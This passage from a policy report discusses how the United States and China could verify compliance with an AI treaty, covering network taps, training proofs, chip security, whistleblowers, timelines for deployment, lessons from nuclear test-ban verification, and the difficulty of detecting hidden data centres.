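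Shih and colleagues say that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will require research, testing, and help from public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already identified verification as suitable for joint research. One reason is that rivals can work on a tap or a proof checker without showing each other how to build a better model. Joint work also gives each side a chance to find ways the other could cheat before a treaty depends on the equipment.

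American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in two Joint Verification Experiments. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) recommends preparing the technical work before a political opportunity arises and proposes an exchange of verification experts. In an AI version of the experiment, each country could train a small, harmless model under the other's taps and secretly plant violations for the visitors to find. The results would give both sides a measured error rate.

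This kind of research needs direction from governments. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says its engineers need to know which claims matter most, because some of their tools work for several rules and others for only one.

### How soon could the tools be ready?

Proponents give very different timetables for the parts of a verification system.

| Measure | Time needed | Source of the estimate |
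|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration of a secure network gateway | A few months | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Within two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Deployable proof of concept for training proofs | About three years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules for data-centre computation | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
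| Special verification chips | Six to ten years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

The estimates describe different stages. Even after a gateway works in a laboratory, much work would remain before every large data centre had taps and guarded rooms. One advantage of taps is that states could fit them to existing cables, whereas new chips would take years to replace those already in use.

Some of the technology already works between parties that trust each other more than the United States and China do. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a pilot in which OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used confidential computing, which relies on protected regions of chips, to produce evidence about an AI system. The article argues that others could use the approach at scale today. That may be true for companies and regulators, but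 the pilot did not have to withstand a government determined to break into its own machines.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but the three technical layers still need substantial research.

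Several imperfect layers can add up to good protection. If each of the six had a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 percent.

However, a hidden data centre has no verification chips, taps or meters, so only the three layers that rely on people would remain. The chance would fall to about 66 percent.

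Harack and colleagues base their five-year estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties cover even the secret work of armed forces and intelligence agencies. They add that better verification can change what is politically possible, as new ways of checking missiles did before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Their estimate still depends on a serious effort that neither government has announced.

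### Doubts about the whole approach

Politicians may not trust mathematics they can't check themselves. A minister can watch three green lights come on for a known piece of plutonium, but would need specialists to explain why a 200-kilobyte file proves anything about a training run. Opponents of a treaty would find other specialists to describe possible flaws, and recently discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography would help their case.

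Daley describes how a similar argument hampered the nuclear test ban. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. No instrument could determine the right number, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a wider ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

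One reply is that governments already depend on experts for seismology and for their own secret communications. Each side could write its own program to check the other's proofs and test it on false records. Daley recommends that both sides approve the threat models before testing and that the tests be repeated independently, so that opponents would need evidence for any new objection. This would not persuade everyone, but it would limit the argument to measured risks. Panda urges negotiators not to plan only for the worst case, and considers political obstacles to nuclear verification more important than technical ones.

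Classified sites may also stay closed whatever the experts say. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that disputes over sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. The INF Treaty shows that rivals sometimes accept very intrusive inspections. However, its inspectors were looking for missiles, which are much easier to tell apart from civilian equipment than a forbidden training run is from a permitted one.

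The objection about hidden machines is harder to answer. In the example with private checks, the agreement needed a detection chance of about 36 percent. If the chance of finding a hidden data centre were only 10 percent, even perfect proofs at every declared site would not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure of 10,000 H100s for what satellites can reliably find rests on a single analysis. They also note that researchers have hardly studied what happens when a state tries to conceal a site.

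The main reply is that a large secret needs many people to keep it. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent,

well above what the example requires. If the state chooses its staff so carefully that each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, the total falls to 18 percent, which is too low. Nobody can measure these chances beforehand, and Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear for this reason. Tracking chips from the factory would make a hidden site harder to equip, but it would not reveal chips that a state had already set aside.

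The two governments would also have to decide what happens after a violation, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze. Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on a series of consequences, beginning with closer inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. These consequences would have to take effect quickly, because a state that has finished a forbidden model can copy it before the other side responds.
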